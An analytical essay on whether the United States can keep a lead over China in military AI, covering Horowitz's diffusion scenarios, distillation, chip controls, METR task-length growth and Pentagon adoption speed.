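Soviet leaders for years put speed ahead of quietness in their submarines, and China waited about 13 years before it began serious work on a stealth fighter. The United States cannot expect a similar delay in AI. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* notes that China published a national AI strategy in 2017 that called for the country to gain a first-mover advantage. Alibaba, Moonshot and other Chinese companies now sell models that compete with American ones.

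China is also well placed to power more data centres. Dotterrer puts its electricity generating capacity at more than double America's and says it is adding capacity 15 times as fast. China is behind in chips and in money, with the big American technology companies spending five times as much on AI as their Chinese counterparts. But it is certainly trying to catch up, so Chinese indifference will not protect the American lead.

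### Horowitz's two scenarios

Horowitz describes two ways military AI could develop. In the first, armed forces mostly use the same kinds of algorithm as businesses, and capable countries copy each other quickly. An early leader gains little from the technology itself, so the armed forces that reorganise best around it gain the advantage. Horowitz compares this to Germany's victory over France in 1940, when both sides had tanks, radios and aircraft but Germany combined them better.

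In the second scenario, the most valuable military systems have no close civilian equivalent. Horowitz's main example is software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed. Secret defence research would produce it, and rivals would have to steal it or work out how to build it from what they could observe. The leader could stay ahead much longer, and only a few great powers would be able to compete.

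In a later essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz expected the first kind of use to be more common and the second to matter more when it occurred. He also suggested that American experience of war could supply training data that China lacks, though simulations might partly make up for that lack.

The 2026 war with Iran is an early test of the two scenarios. American forces used large language models, through a system called Maven, to rank targets and plan groups of strikes while the situation kept changing. This is close to Horowitz's example of purely military AI, except that the language models came from commercial companies, while the data, the links to weapons and the officers' training did not. So far the evidence fits a mixture of the two scenarios, in which the core technology spreads quickly and the military system around it slowly.

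### Weeks, months or longer

Dotterrer calls the rapid spread of AI methods "idea fluidity". He thinks nobody can control chips as tightly as governments control enriched uranium, so he concludes that the United States should expect its advantage to come from using new models sooner than its rivals.

His examples support "months" better than "weeks". The programmers who improved Llama within weeks started with Meta's finished weights, and adapting a model is much easier than training one from scratch. Chinese companies took months to build on DeepSeek's methods. Even a delay of months is very short for military technology. In an interview with Horowitz, Schneider compared the three years it took to follow the United States to the hydrogen bomb with the three months it might take to follow an AI model that a rival can distil.

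In Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026), Scharre argues that AI will not give the United States the kind of lead it had in stealth, and he describes the present position as essentially parity. He still wants tighter chip controls, because a country needs computing power to use a model as well as to train it. If two countries have the same model, the one with five times as many chips can run five times as many copies. Those copies could search five times as much software for weaknesses or examine five times as many satellite images.

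Scharre also wants American companies to share information about distillation and the United States to sanction foreign companies that practise it. He thinks such measures might extend a three-month American lead to 18 months. In his view, the country could use that time to adopt the technology and repair defences, but he does not expect a lasting advantage.

Eighteen months could mean a great deal if AI keeps improving at its recent pace. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of task they can do was doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures a task by the time a skilled person needs for it and counts the length at which a model succeeds half the time. If both countries improve at that rate, a lag of L months produces a gap of

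2^(L/3.6)

The best public models could then do tasks of up to 27 hours.

| Lag | Gap in task length | What the follower can do when the leader reaches 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 15 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 8.5 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | 2.7 hours |
| 18 months | 32 times | 50 minutes |

A six-month lag is therefore about a threefold gap in task length. If task length doubled only once a year, the gap would be 1.4 times. METR's tasks are mostly in software, and AI that can do tasks three times as long does not make an army three times as strong. But the table shows why a lag that would have been trivial in submarines may matter in AI.

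The gap could widen further if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a leader is six months ahead when its models double the speed of its research. Six months later the follower has models as good as those and doubles its speed too. The follower is still six months behind, but the leader now makes as much progress in six months as it used to make in a year. The tasks its models can complete are therefore about ten times as long as those the follower's models can, up from about three times. For the lag itself to grow, the leader needs something the follower cannot get by waiting. This is most likely to be computing power, because a company with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments.

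Horowitz once expected falling computing costs to help followers. Computing has become cheaper, but companies now use so much of it that working at the frontier costs more than ever. That expense keeps most countries out, but it may not stop China, which can afford to spend heavily and is trying to make its own chips.

Horowitz also doubts that AI research has a finish line where the first country to arrive wins everything. He told Schneider that American companies might make the breakthroughs while the American government was slow to adopt them. The Pentagon has ordered its staff to put new commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release. If they meet that deadline, and China has an equivalent model three months after the American release and also needs 30 days, American forces get a three-month advantage. If the Pentagon takes six months instead, Chinese forces will be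 using their model two months before American forces are using theirs.
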